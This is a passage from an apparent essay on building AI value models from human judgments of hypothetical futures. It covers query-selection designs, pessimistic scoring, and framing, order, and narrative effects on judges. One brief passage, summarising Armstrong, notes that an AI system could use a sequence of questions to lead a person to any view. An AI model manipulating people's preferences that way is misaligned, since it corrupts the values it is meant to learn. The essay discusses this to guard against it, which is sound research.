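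With larger fractions, effects are aliased only with terms that developers are willing to ignore. For 20 features, a known design uses 512 futures, one in every 2,048, and mixes main effects and pairwise interactions only with interactions among three or more features. Arranging the 512 futures in a ring and comparing each with the next gives 512 comparisons, which determine all 210 weights. If ten judges each went round the ring in a different random order, their 5,120 answers would give each feature's effect a standard error of about 0.04, provided most comparisons were close. At $20 an answer, this costs about $100,000, the same as having ten judges each read 1,000 futures.

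Comparing each future with its exact opposite provides no information about any of the 190 interactions between features, because reversing two features leaves their product unchanged. These pairs seem ideal because all 20 features differ, so intuition is a poor guide to choosing pairs.

Suppose there is a twenty-first feature, whether people can leave the simulated worlds, and the answer is yes in every future shown. Its entry in z is always zero, so M has a zero eigenvalue however many labels we collect. The same problem affects the feature's 20 interactions. If people can always leave, "equal income" and "equal income where people can leave" are the same column of numbers, so the data determine only the sum of their weights.

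A value model will still return a score for a locked world. Many training methods add a penalty that favours small weights, which would set the weight on the lock itself to zero and split the credit for equal income evenly between the two columns. The model would then treat the lock as harmless and predict that equal income makes no difference in a locked world, though no judge said either of these things. Removing the 21 gaps takes at least 21 comparisons involving locked worlds.

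Factorial designs also produce combinations that make no sense, such as a city where machines do all the paid work and everyone lives on wages. Designers usually forbid these, but then some features appear together more often in the remaining futures, and some eigenvalues shrink.

### Scoring the next question

A factorial design fixes the questions in advance, but developers can also choose each question based on earlier answers. One common rule, D-optimality, picks the comparison that most increases the determinant of the design matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues. With eigenvalues of 80,000 and 20, another comparison of working households raises the product by 0.01%, while one involving an heir raises it by 10%. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a rule of this kind to choose both the question and the judge, on the grounds that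 weak evidence in any direction can lead the model to rank answers wrongly.

Zhao and Jun object that D-optimality is based only on how uncertain a score gap is and ignores whether the winner is already clear. A pair with an estimated gap of 3, give or take 2, has a clear winner, while a pair with a gap of 0.2, give or take 1, does not, even though its gap is estimated more precisely. Their rule subtracts the size of the gap from the margin of error and asks about the pair with the largest result. Here the results are −1 and 0.8, so it asks about the second pair. On a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, the rule predicted held-out choices better than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimality did well early and then stalled.

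For choosing among futures, though, the closest pairs may not deserve the money. If two futures nearly tie, recommending the wrong one costs little.

A neural network has no short list of features, so developers usually look for disagreement among several networks instead. One of ReQueST's four acquisition functions does this, and for a single step its score is the same quantity as expected information gain:

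gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a 50-50 prediction and close to 0 for a near-certain one. In the city example, one model gives future A a 98% chance against B and the other gives it 2%. Their average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.14 bits, so the gain is 0.86 bits.

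### How much selection has saved

The largest claimed reduction in the number of choices needed comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on fewer than 20,000 choices between pairs of its own answers, and matched a standard method that used 200,000. For each question, the model wrote sixteen answers, and the algorithm picked the pair whose predicted winner varied most across 100 small networks. When a question asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

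Part of this gain came from updating the language model after every 64 choices instead of training it once at the end. Another AI model, trained on real human feedback, simulated all the choices. Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving at a million choices, but that is an extrapolation from a fitted curve.

Savings with human labels have been smaller. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used existing human choices between summaries, and found that information gain alone did no better than random selection on summaries of Reddit posts. Information gain scores each query separately, so the top-scoring queries can be near-copies of one another. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct. For the city, this would mean paying for a hundred judgments of slightly different locked worlds.

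Melo and colleagues added a second term that rewards prompts far from those already chosen. Their method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which the training data didn't include. The gain on unfamiliar material is more relevant here, although news articles differ from Reddit posts much less than future C differs from the present.

Other studies found no saving. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of selecting pairs of chatbot answers for training models of up to 7 billion parameters. Selection took about 20 times as long as random choice and gave no consistent improvement in how often judges preferred the trained model. Selection did protect the weakest model, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs. But the selection rule kept the pairs whose scores differed most according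 to the model being trained. Under Bradley-Terry, those are the pairs where the judge's preference is most predictable, so the result is stronger evidence against that rule than against choosing pairs by information gain.

Oh and colleagues suspect that random pairs did well because the model's own answers were already varied and relevant. Generated futures often lack that variety and relevance. For example, GPT-4's stories about well-being kept returning to mental harm. Selecting which futures to ask about helps more when the pool is that repetitive.

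In simulations of robots learning what people prefer, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that choosing queries by information gain took fewer questions than random choice when there were few features, but more at the highest number of features tested. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports gains on many simulated robot tasks with artificial labels. With labels from a crowd of people, none of its methods did better with active selection than with random choice, perhaps because the crowd held several conflicting preferences that a single model couldn't fit.

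### Caution about futures with little evidence

Whatever method developers use, some futures will have almost no evidence behind their scores when the AI system has to act. Pessimism is the practice of marking such options down. Because the scores have no fixed zero, developers need a reference, such as the city as it is today, and z is then the difference between a proposed future and the reference:

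pessimistic score = w·z − κ √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Here H is the design matrix with each comparison weighted by p(1 − p), the square root is the standard error of the estimated gap, and κ sets the degree of caution. Suppose one automation law has an estimated gain of 1 with a standard error of 0.2, and another, which leads to future A, has an estimated gain of 2 with a standard error of 2.5. With κ = 1, the scores are 0.8 and −0.5, so the system recommends the first law. If z has any component in a direction where H has a zero eigenvalue, the standard error is infinite and the system never recommends that future. *Dual Active Learning* also chooses queries to reduce uncertainty and then applies a similar pessimistic step.

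Pessimism biases the model towards familiar futures. A wonderful future unlike any that people have judged would score below a mediocre one that resembles the present. Pessimism therefore works best when developers also ask more questions. If a future has a high estimate but a low pessimistic score, they should show it to judges before ruling it out. Pessimism also penalises only the uncertainty that its formula can measure.

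### Where good query selection fails

The design matrix covers only the listed features. A language model asked to write locked worlds may write all of them in a gloomy tone, so that tone and lock always change together. The value model could then learn that people dislike gloomy prose, even though the eigenvalues for the 21 listed features look excellent.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who based moral choices on features missing from the learning program's data. The more features were missing, the smaller the advantage of actively selected questions over random ones. The advantage also shrank when the simulated people used many feature interactions that the program's model left out.

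As a precaution, developers can spend perhaps a tenth of the budget on random pairs and keep them out of training. If the value model predicts those answers badly, the list is probably missing a feature, and developers can look for it in the futures the model gets most wrong. Random pairs help because they don't depend on the list, but they still depend on what the generator tends to write. If it never writes a locked world, random pairs won't include one. Judges may name the missing feature if developers ask for their reasons. The set of options shown can also shift how a group ranks them, and no design matrix captures this effect.

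The networks in an ensemble can all agree and still be wrong. If every network trains with the same penalty on data where the exit is always open, they will all learn that whether the exit is locked doesn't matter. Their predictions then won't differ, so a search for disagreement will never select a future where it is locked. Asghari and colleagues partly fix this by adding a random network, which training never changes, to each of their 100 networks, so that the predictions vary wherever the data don't determine them. But all 100 use the same internal summary of the text, and if that summary omits the sentence about the exit, they can't disagree about its effect.

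Measures of novelty also depend on a summary of each future, usually an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text or image. Novelty is then the distance between embeddings. Two 7,000-word histories that differ only in the words "nobody may leave" could have almost identical embeddings, while moving the story from Lagos to Oslo might change the embedding a lot. A search for novel futures would then collect many judgments about different cities and few about whether people can leave. Melo and colleagues also warn that their method may favour nonsensical prompts if the embedding places them far apart. Developers can test for these problems with little work by editing a sentence that should matter, paraphrasing one that shouldn't, and checking which change moves the embedding further.

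Judges may not be able to answer the most informative question well. ReQueST's search produced illegible images when it wasn't constrained to realistic ones, but clear questions can also be too hard. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney. When some pairs came up again in later sessions, people departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time, and seemingly more often on pairs they found difficult. Query selection favors close calls, so it may collect the least reliable answers.

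In the simulations, one of the two active methods kept its advantage over random questions when people had fixed weights and were inconsistent only because they made more mistakes on close calls. The advantage nearly always vanished when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. The weights of someone who has never thought about life in future C may well vary in this way.

*MAPLE* (2024) avoids questions that are too hard by ranking possible queries by how informative they are, then having a language model check the top ones in order until it judges that a person could answer one. For the city, this filter would tend to remove the strangest futures, where evidence is scarcest. Developers who use such a filter can recompute the design matrix without the removed queries. If an eigenvalue falls to nearly zero, they need to describe the removed futures more clearly, because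 more easy questions about other futures won't raise it.

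## How wording, order and comparison change a judgment

After choosing a pair of futures, developers have to word the two descriptions, decide which comes first, and decide whether a judge sees both together or rates each alone. These choices don't change what happens in either future, but survey researchers and psychologists have known for decades that they can change which one people prefer.

### The same facts in different words

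A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by a change in wording that leaves the facts the same. The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between a safe programme and a gamble. One group of 152 read that the safe programme would save 200 people, while the gamble had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the safe programme. Another group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the safe programme 400 people would die, while the gamble had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the safe programme.

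Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, their account of choice under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that gaining or losing n lives feels like a gain or loss of √n. The safe programme is then a gain of √200, or about 14, and the gamble is a gain of a third of √600, or about 8. In the version about deaths, the safe programme is a loss of √400, or 20, and the gamble is a loss of two thirds of √600, or about 16. People would therefore prefer the safe programme when the reference point is 600 deaths and the gamble when it is no deaths.

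The effect replicates well, though at a smaller size. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the disease problem with 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries. The standardised effect was 0.60, a gap of a little under 30 percentage points between the two wordings. In the original it was 1.13, a gap of 50 points. The effect size hardly varied between samples beyond what chance would produce, so recruiting judges from more places would not have cancelled the effect, at least within this mostly Western range.

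Part of the effect may come from what the wording leaves out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a hopeful reader may imagine that some of them survive too. In that case, readers of the two versions are partly judging different futures, as Ana and Ben were with the simulated worlds.

Other changes of wording affect answers much more or much less than one would expect. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said that the United States should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said that it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found an even larger gap, though its size varied a lot from sample to sample. A later project, *Many Labs 2* (2018), tested whether people trust one another less when a story about a water shortage calls them "consumers" instead of "individuals". The label lowered trust by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale in the original study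 of 77 people, but by only 0.18 points in *Many Labs 2*, which had 6,608. So developers can't rely on intuition to tell whether "the law bars machines from most paid work" will get the same answers as "the law does not allow machines to do most paid work", and have to test both.

Futures A and B can be described in terms of gains or losses, just as the disease was. Suppose that in future A, where machines do nearly all paid work, 10 of every 60 of the city's current paid jobs still exist in 2080. In future B, where the law protects those jobs, all 60 still exist.

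| Wording | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Households receive 8 units, and 10 of every 60 jobs remain | Households earn 4 units, and all 60 jobs remain |
| Losses | Households receive 8 units, and 50 of every 60 jobs disappear | Households earn 4 units, and no jobs disappear |

The two rows contain the same facts. If people weigh losses more heavily than gains, as prospect theory holds, more judges should choose B after reading the row about losses. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, so the later numbers for A and B are invented.

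### What the judge saw before

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise protects people from order effects. In a 2012 study, they showed moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and to other people. One set was based on the trolley problem and included a case in which someone saves several lives by pushing a person into the train's path. The order changed philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, they had some participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effects, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were no less affected than the rest. The wording of a version of the disease problem also changed philosophers' answers.

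These results suggest that neither hiring ethicists as judges nor warning judges about the problem is a promising way to solve it.

Order matters in ordinary surveys as well. In 1950, Hyman and Sheatsley reported that Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters to the United States if they had first answered whether communist countries should admit American reporters. People who have claimed a right for their own side seem to feel obliged to grant it to the other. Klein and colleagues repeated the study, usually asking about North Korea, and found a standardised effect of 0.30 (a gap of roughly 15 percentage points), larger than the original 0.16.

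An effect of that size is easy to miss. Only 36% of the 36 samples showed it clearly on their own. A pilot study with 80 judges would detect a 15-point gap about a quarter of the time, and detecting it four times out of five would take around 340 judges. Finding no order effect in a small pilot is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

People judging the city could feel the same pressure to be consistent. A judge who sees future B first, and approves of its law keeping machines out of most jobs, may then feel bound to disapprove of the simulated worlds in future C. If C came first, the same judge might decide that adults can spend their days as they like, and then find the law in B hard to defend.

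### One at a time or side by side

In joint evaluation, judges see the options together, and in separate evaluation each judge sees only one. The behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that the two can give opposite results. He asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, one that looked new and one that had a torn cover but twice as many entries. People who saw both offered more for the torn one, but those who saw only the intact one offered more than those who saw only the torn one.

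Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary ought to have, so the number means little until they can compare it with another dictionary's, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Large studies have replicated a related effect, in which a cheaper gift seems more generous than an expensive one when people see only one of the two.

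A judge who reads only about future A can't easily tell whether the city's income of 8 units is a lot, just as with the number of entries in a dictionary. The loss of 50 jobs in every 60 is easy to recognize as bad, like the torn cover. Future B could therefore get higher ratings from judges who see one future each, while judges who see both choose A.

Tversky and Kahneman found that people can evaluate choices separately even when they are on the same page. They asked 150 people to make two decisions:

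- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, while only 3% did the reverse. But the popular combination is worse. It gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, whereas the other gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. When the researchers showed the combined figures to 86 other people, all 86 chose the better option. With smaller stakes and real payouts, 60% of a further group still chose the worse combination.

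Judges who rate an automation law and an income law separately could approve both, even if they would reject the city that the two laws produce together. This is a reason to show judges whole futures, which include the combined effects of both laws.

### How bad would human extinction be?

The closest test that uses futures is about human extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Choosing the second means treating extinction as uniquely bad, because only extinction also ends humanity's future.

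Some participants read only the outcomes. Others also read a reminder to consider long-term consequences, which pointed out that humanity could recover from the loss of many people but not from extinction. A third group read that survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
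| Bare outcomes | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| With the reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| With a utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The utopian text changes the facts, so people can reasonably answer differently after reading it. In a separate survey, Schubert and colleagues found that Americans expected the future to be about as good as the present, and that those who expected a better one thought extinction worse. People who read the bare outcomes presumably imagined an ordinary future. The reminder is closer to a framing effect, since it contains almost nothing a participant couldn't have worked out, yet it more than doubled the share in both samples. But it also directed people's attention, and the utopian text was much longer and more emotional than the others, which can change judgments by itself.

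The answer matters for a value model because it determines which risks an AI system would take. Suppose someone values no catastrophe at 0, the death of 80% at −2 and extinction at −3. A coin toss between no catastrophe and extinction is worth −1.5 on average, so this person would prefer it to the certain death of 80%. Someone who finds extinction uniquely bad, and puts the death of 80% at −1 instead, would refuse the coin toss. If developers took the British answers literally and followed the majority, their system would gamble on extinction after training on the bare outcomes but refuse to after training on the utopian version.

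Ordinary comparisons wouldn't show the difference, because both versions of this person prefer no catastrophe to 80% of people dying, and 80% dying to extinction. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates the size of a gap from how often judges disagree, and here they mostly agree. To learn which gap is larger, developers have to ask about the gaps directly or ask people to choose between gambles.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to be society's highest priority. One group first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median answer about extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't noticeably change how people divided resources between preventing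 extinction and things like healthcare and education. The order of the questions would therefore affect a value model trained on the stated thresholds, but have little effect on one trained on the trade-offs.

In another of the surveys, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. When 251 others ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. This looks like the difference between separate and joint evaluation, but the surveys asked different people and were nearly two years apart, and agreeing with a strong statement is easier than ranking a list.

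Another pair of results is harder to explain. Two control groups, recruited on the same website two months apart, answered almost the same question about trade-offs on a scale from −3 to 3. One group leaned towards preventing extinction, averaging 0.54, and the other leaned away from it, averaging −0.68. The groups had answered different questions beforehand, and the wording differed slightly. Coleman and colleagues also suggest comparing general questions about extinction with questions about one specific cause. Their questions listed advanced AI among several possible causes, so the results don't show how people judge a future that AI in particular has shaped.

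### Noise averages out and shared bias does not

Tired or careless judges make mistakes in both directions. Suppose 80% of judges really prefer one future to another, but a fifth of all judges answer at random. The observed share falls to 74%, and the score gap in the fitted model falls from 1.39 to 1.05. The gap is too small, but it still favors the future that most judges prefer, because random mistakes of this kind never turn a majority into a minority. More judges will measure this smaller gap more precisely.

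Adding judges does not correct a bias that they share. Suppose 60% of judges choose future A when they read the gains wording, but only 40% do when they read the losses wording. If the developers use only the losses wording, the fitted gap between A and B is −0.41, in favour of B. The range within two standard errors of that estimate is about −0.81 to 0 with 100 judges, and about −0.45 to −0.36 with 10,000. The extra judges make the estimate much more precise, but the gains wording would still have favoured A.

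The developers couldn't detect this problem from the data, because even random pairs kept out of training would use the same wording. The wording never varies, as with the locked exit in the previous section, so the model can't separate the effect of the wording from the value of the futures.

To separate them, developers can show each wording to half the judges and add a frame term to the formula:

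log-odds of choosing A over B = V(A) − V(B) + f × s

The variable s records the wording, and f is the size of its effect. If s is 1 for gains and −1 for losses, the best fit gives a gap of 0 and an f of 0.41. In the fitted model, the two futures are equally good and the whole difference in answers comes from the wording.

But that result depends on how the developers code s. If they use 0 for gains and 1 for losses, the same answers give a gap of 0.41 in favour of A and an f of −0.81. If they use 0 for losses and 1 for gains, the gap is 0.41 in favour of B. All three models fit the data equally well and differ only in which wording counts as neutral. Coding the wordings as 1 and −1 assumes that the truth lies exactly halfway between them, and the developers can't test that assumption with these data.

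A frame term estimated from one pair may not fit another, because wording might change how much people care about jobs but not how much they care about income. Letting wording alter the weight on each of the city's 20 features would add 20 weights, and developers would need comparisons that vary the wording of each feature separately.

### One-step hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *One-step hypothetical preferences* (2019) that people's answers can have value even if they change with the wording. He points out that people hold few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about their politics or their taste in music, but a question would bring either to mind. Armstrong uses "hypothetical" to mean a short event, such as a friend's question or an email, that makes a person picture a situation and judge it. A one-step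 hypothetical introduces an issue the person has never considered. His example is whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Futures A, B and C would also be one-step hypotheticals for most people.

Armstrong sets conditions meant to stop the questioning from changing the person. Each questioning event should be short and the first of its kind within a limited period, such as a week. Otherwise an AI system could use a series of questions to lead someone to any view. He doesn't expect anyone to ask a person every possible question. The AI would estimate the person's answer to each one and use these estimates as evidence of their values.

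Armstrong expects people's answers about hypothetical futures to contradict each other, depending on phrasing and timing, more often than answers to familiar questions do. He still treats them as evidence because they aren't completely random and because how they change with the phrasing is itself informative. If people's opinion of a future changes when a description mentions lost jobs but not when it mentions lost commutes, developers learn that work matters to those people, though not how much.

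One reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people into a choice that they later stick to and rationalise. Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both, and that later rationalising isn't a concern because nobody would actually carry out all these interventions. But developers who collect training data do put such questions to real people, so rationalising is a concern for them. A judge may pick a future on a whim and sincerely defend it days later.

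Short questions can also be leading. The two descriptions of future A in the table differ by a few words. If a language model writes such descriptions, its small habits of phrasing could shift thousands of answers in the same direction.

Following Armstrong's conditions literally would be slow. At one question per judge per week, 200 judges would need nearly a year to make 10,000 judgments. Developers could relax the rule and record each judge's first answer separately from the later ones. If the first answers differ systematically from the rest, the earlier questions are probably influencing later answers.

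### Remedies, and the answer to believe

Most of the precautions take little extra work. Developers can have several people or models describe each future and split the judges among the versions. This adds writing but no reading time for the judges. At least one version should give both halves of each figure, such as "10 of every 60 jobs remain and 50 disappear". To balance the order, developers can show A first to half the judges and B first to the other half, as Barnett and colleagues did with their stories about news, and shuffle the sequence of pairs for each judge. An extra term for whichever future came first, built like the frame term, then measures the effect of order within a pair.

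Developers can also have some judges rate single futures while others compare pairs. Single ratings can show whether a future is acceptable, which comparisons can't. If the two groups rank A and B differently, the cause is probably a feature like the 8 units of income, which judges can't evaluate without a comparison. Adding today's typical income to the description might be enough to make the rankings agree.

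These measures detect and balance the effects, but they don't settle which answer to use when the answers still differ. Tversky and Kahneman compare framing to looking at two mountains from different places. If the taller one seems to change with the viewpoint, at least one impression must be wrong, but options may not have true values the way mountains have true heights. In the problem with two gambles, everybody accepted the combined version once they saw it, which is a good reason to think that version is right. Tversky and Kahneman don't think the disease problem has such an obvious solution, and requiring people to be consistent only rules out contradictory answers.

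Tversky and Kahneman suggest asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" For the city, this is one reason to have judges evaluate each future separately. Residents of future A will never visit B, so a difference that judges notice only when they compare the two may hardly affect anybody's life. But a council has to choose between the futures, and it would be strange to ignore an income twice as high because residents wouldn't know what they were missing. Tversky and Kahneman also concede that framing can change the experience itself. A resident who thinks of the equal income as compensation for a lost job may feel worse than one who thinks of it as a share of the city's wealth. When that happens, they write, adopting a frame is "an ethically significant act".

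Schubert and colleagues put more trust in reflection. They suspect that answers to the bare question partly reflect a failure to think about the long term, and that more careful thought might lead more people to find extinction uniquely bad. In the British and American samples, participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to give that answer. So were people who had made preventing extinction their main cause, 86% of whom gave it even with the bare outcomes. But those people may have different values, and researchers could remind participants of the suffering of the people who die just as well as of the future. Coleman and colleagues gave people 10 to 15 minutes of more general training in how to weigh probabilities against stakes, and it did not change their priorities.

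In Tan and colleagues' view, people may have no true preference that any wording could reveal. Developers would then have to decide which way of asking is fairest, a moral and political choice that they can't make by fitting a better model. Group discussion may help people reach a settled view, although the philosophers' results suggest that thinking harder may not be enough.

In the meantime, developers can at least keep a value model from being overconfident. With 10,000 judges, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 0.02, but that covers only the random part of their disagreement. The wording moves the gap by 0.41 in either direction, about twenty times as much. Developers can add this variation to the uncertainty in the pessimistic score described in the previous section. An AI system using the model would then have no grounds for recommending either future from these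 answers, and could report to the council that the choice between A and B depends on how the jobs are described.

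## How detail and storytelling change a judgment

Developers can reword a description without changing its facts, but eventually they also have to add facts. "Most people spend most of their waking hours in simulated worlds" has too little detail to judge, so a generator adds dates, laws and a nurse called Mina who visits her dead brother in a simulation every evening. The longer account feels more realistic, but it describes a much narrower future, and judges may trust it more than they should.

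### Why a longer story can seem likelier

Adding an event to a story can't make the story more probable. If the history of future C contains ten events, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole history has a chance of about 11%. People often judge a story more probable when it has more events, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together, although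 the second outcome includes the first. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay about this experiment, points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion.

The invasion gives the break a cause. Tversky and Kahneman think that people naturally ask how likely a break would be if there were an invasion, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for both events together. The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which the forecasters put at 0.22% on its own and 0.36% with a sharp rise in prices. Anyone who imagines such a fall probably thinks of prices anyway. So a detail raises an estimate most when it supplies a convincing cause that readers wouldn't have thought of, as a good storyteller's details do.

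Splitting an event into its parts has a similar effect. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Koehler, attaches probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, in a person's mind, and the person judges A against its alternative B by the formula

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose the support for future C, "most people live in simulated worlds", is 2 and the support for "something else happens" is 8, so a judge gives future C a 20% chance. An organiser then unpacks future C into the ways it might come about: cheap headsets, emptier offices, loneliness, or some other cause. The longer description covers the same event, but if it raises the support to 4, the judge's estimate rises to 33%. If the organiser instead unpacks "something else" into futures A, B and a dozen more, its support might rise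 to 14, and the estimate for future C would fall to 13%. These numbers are invented, but the experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed both effects.

Mistaken probabilities matter even though a value model is meant to learn how good a future is, because developers use plausibility ratings to decide which futures to keep. These ratings will favour the futures with the best plots. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios lead people to favour outcomes reached by a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. For example, an automation law that works as planned makes one tidy story, but the law could fail for any of twenty reasons, such as a recession, a court ruling or a tax revolt. If each has an independent 3% chance of making the law fail, the law has a 46% chance of failing, yet judges who read about any one of these failures will rightly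 rate it implausible.

### Getting lost in a story

Judges may also become less critical as they read. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, use "transportation" for absorption in a story, when the reader's attention, feelings and mental images all centre on its events. They argue that an absorbed reader temporarily loses touch with some real-world facts and is less likely to dispute what the story implies. The story can also feel like the reader's own experience, and the reader may adopt the views of characters they like.

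To measure absorption, readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7 after finishing. The statements cover, for example, whether they could easily picture the events and whether their mind wandered, which counts against absorption. Totals can range from 15 to 105. In most of the experiments, students read a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl called Katie to death in a shopping mall, and scores ranged from 31 to 99.

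More absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's and thought better of its protagonists. In an experiment with 69 people, they also found fewer false notes in the text. People who are easily absorbed may differ from others in many ways, so the most informative experiment is one in which Green and Brock gave 258 participants different instructions on how to read. The instructions that reduced absorption also reduced the change in beliefs. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference, so telling judges that future C is invented probably does little to stop the story from swaying them. The finding about false notes comes from a small sample, but it is a reason to have one group of people check a future for contradictions and another rate how good it is.

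Stories have a modest effect on average. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled dozens of experiments and found that exposure to a story was correlated with responses in line with the story, at 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though the behaviour figure rests on only five studies. If opinion is evenly divided overall, a correlation of 0.17 means a gap of about 17 percentage points in agreement between people who got the story and people who didn't.

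Many of those experiments compared a story with no message, but a developer needs to know whether a story changes judgments more than a plain summary of the same future does. The evidence for that is weaker. In 1982, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on vividness, meaning concrete and colourful presentation, and found little support for the common belief that it makes messages more persuasive. Some later work is consistent with their doubts. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found an overall correlation of 0.063 between narratives and persuasion. Stories in audio and video had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories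 had more influence on people's intentions.

These studies mostly cover topics people already know something about, such as health. Someone reading about future C knows very little that could be used to question the description, so stories might have more influence there. But none of the experiments asked people to rate a future, so it would be a mistake to apply either the 0.17 or the 0.063 to those ratings.

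### One resident for nine million

Stories need characters, so a judge usually sees a society through one or two of its members. The worry has been that people care more about one identified person than about a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, reported that donors gave more to an identified victim than to statistical victims, and that teaching donors about this discrepancy made them give less to the identified victim without giving more to the others.

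The effect has not replicated well. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues (2024). They estimated the effect at zero, with an upper limit of 0.3% of the variation in responses. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated another well-known experiment with 2,003 Americans in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. According to FORRT, they found no evidence that people were willing to contribute more to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

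So Mina probably gets no extra sympathy just for having a name. But a story about her also contains information, and Small and Loewenstein (2003) noted in *Helping a victim or helping the victim* that people may respond to that information rather than to the identification. Her story is a sample of one from a city of nine million. Suppose a judge would rate the lives of 90% of residents in future C at 70 and the other 10% at 20. The average is 65, but a judge who reads about one resident will give a rating of 70 or 20. Generators also don't pick protagonists at random. A writer who wants conflict will choose someone from the unhappy 10%.

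Stating the proportions in the text doesn't guarantee that judges will use them. Scope insensitivity is the tendency for judgments to change little when the number of people affected changes a lot. People may also respond to a proportion when the absolute number is what matters. *Numbing or sensitization*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, reports an attempt to replicate a 1997 study in which people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Developers can measure the problem in their own judges by showing some a version in which the simulated worlds trap 9,000 people and others an otherwise identical version in which they trap 900,000. If the ratings barely differ, the value model will learn that the number hardly matters.

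### Does a distant date make people think abstractly?

According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, socially distant, or unlikely. Someone invited to a wedding next year thinks about love and celebration, but the day before the wedding they think about shoes and taxis. If this effect were strong, judges would rate a city in 2080 on freedom and dignity but next year's city on rents and bus routes, and reading a diary of one resident's day in 2080 would shift their attention back to practical details.

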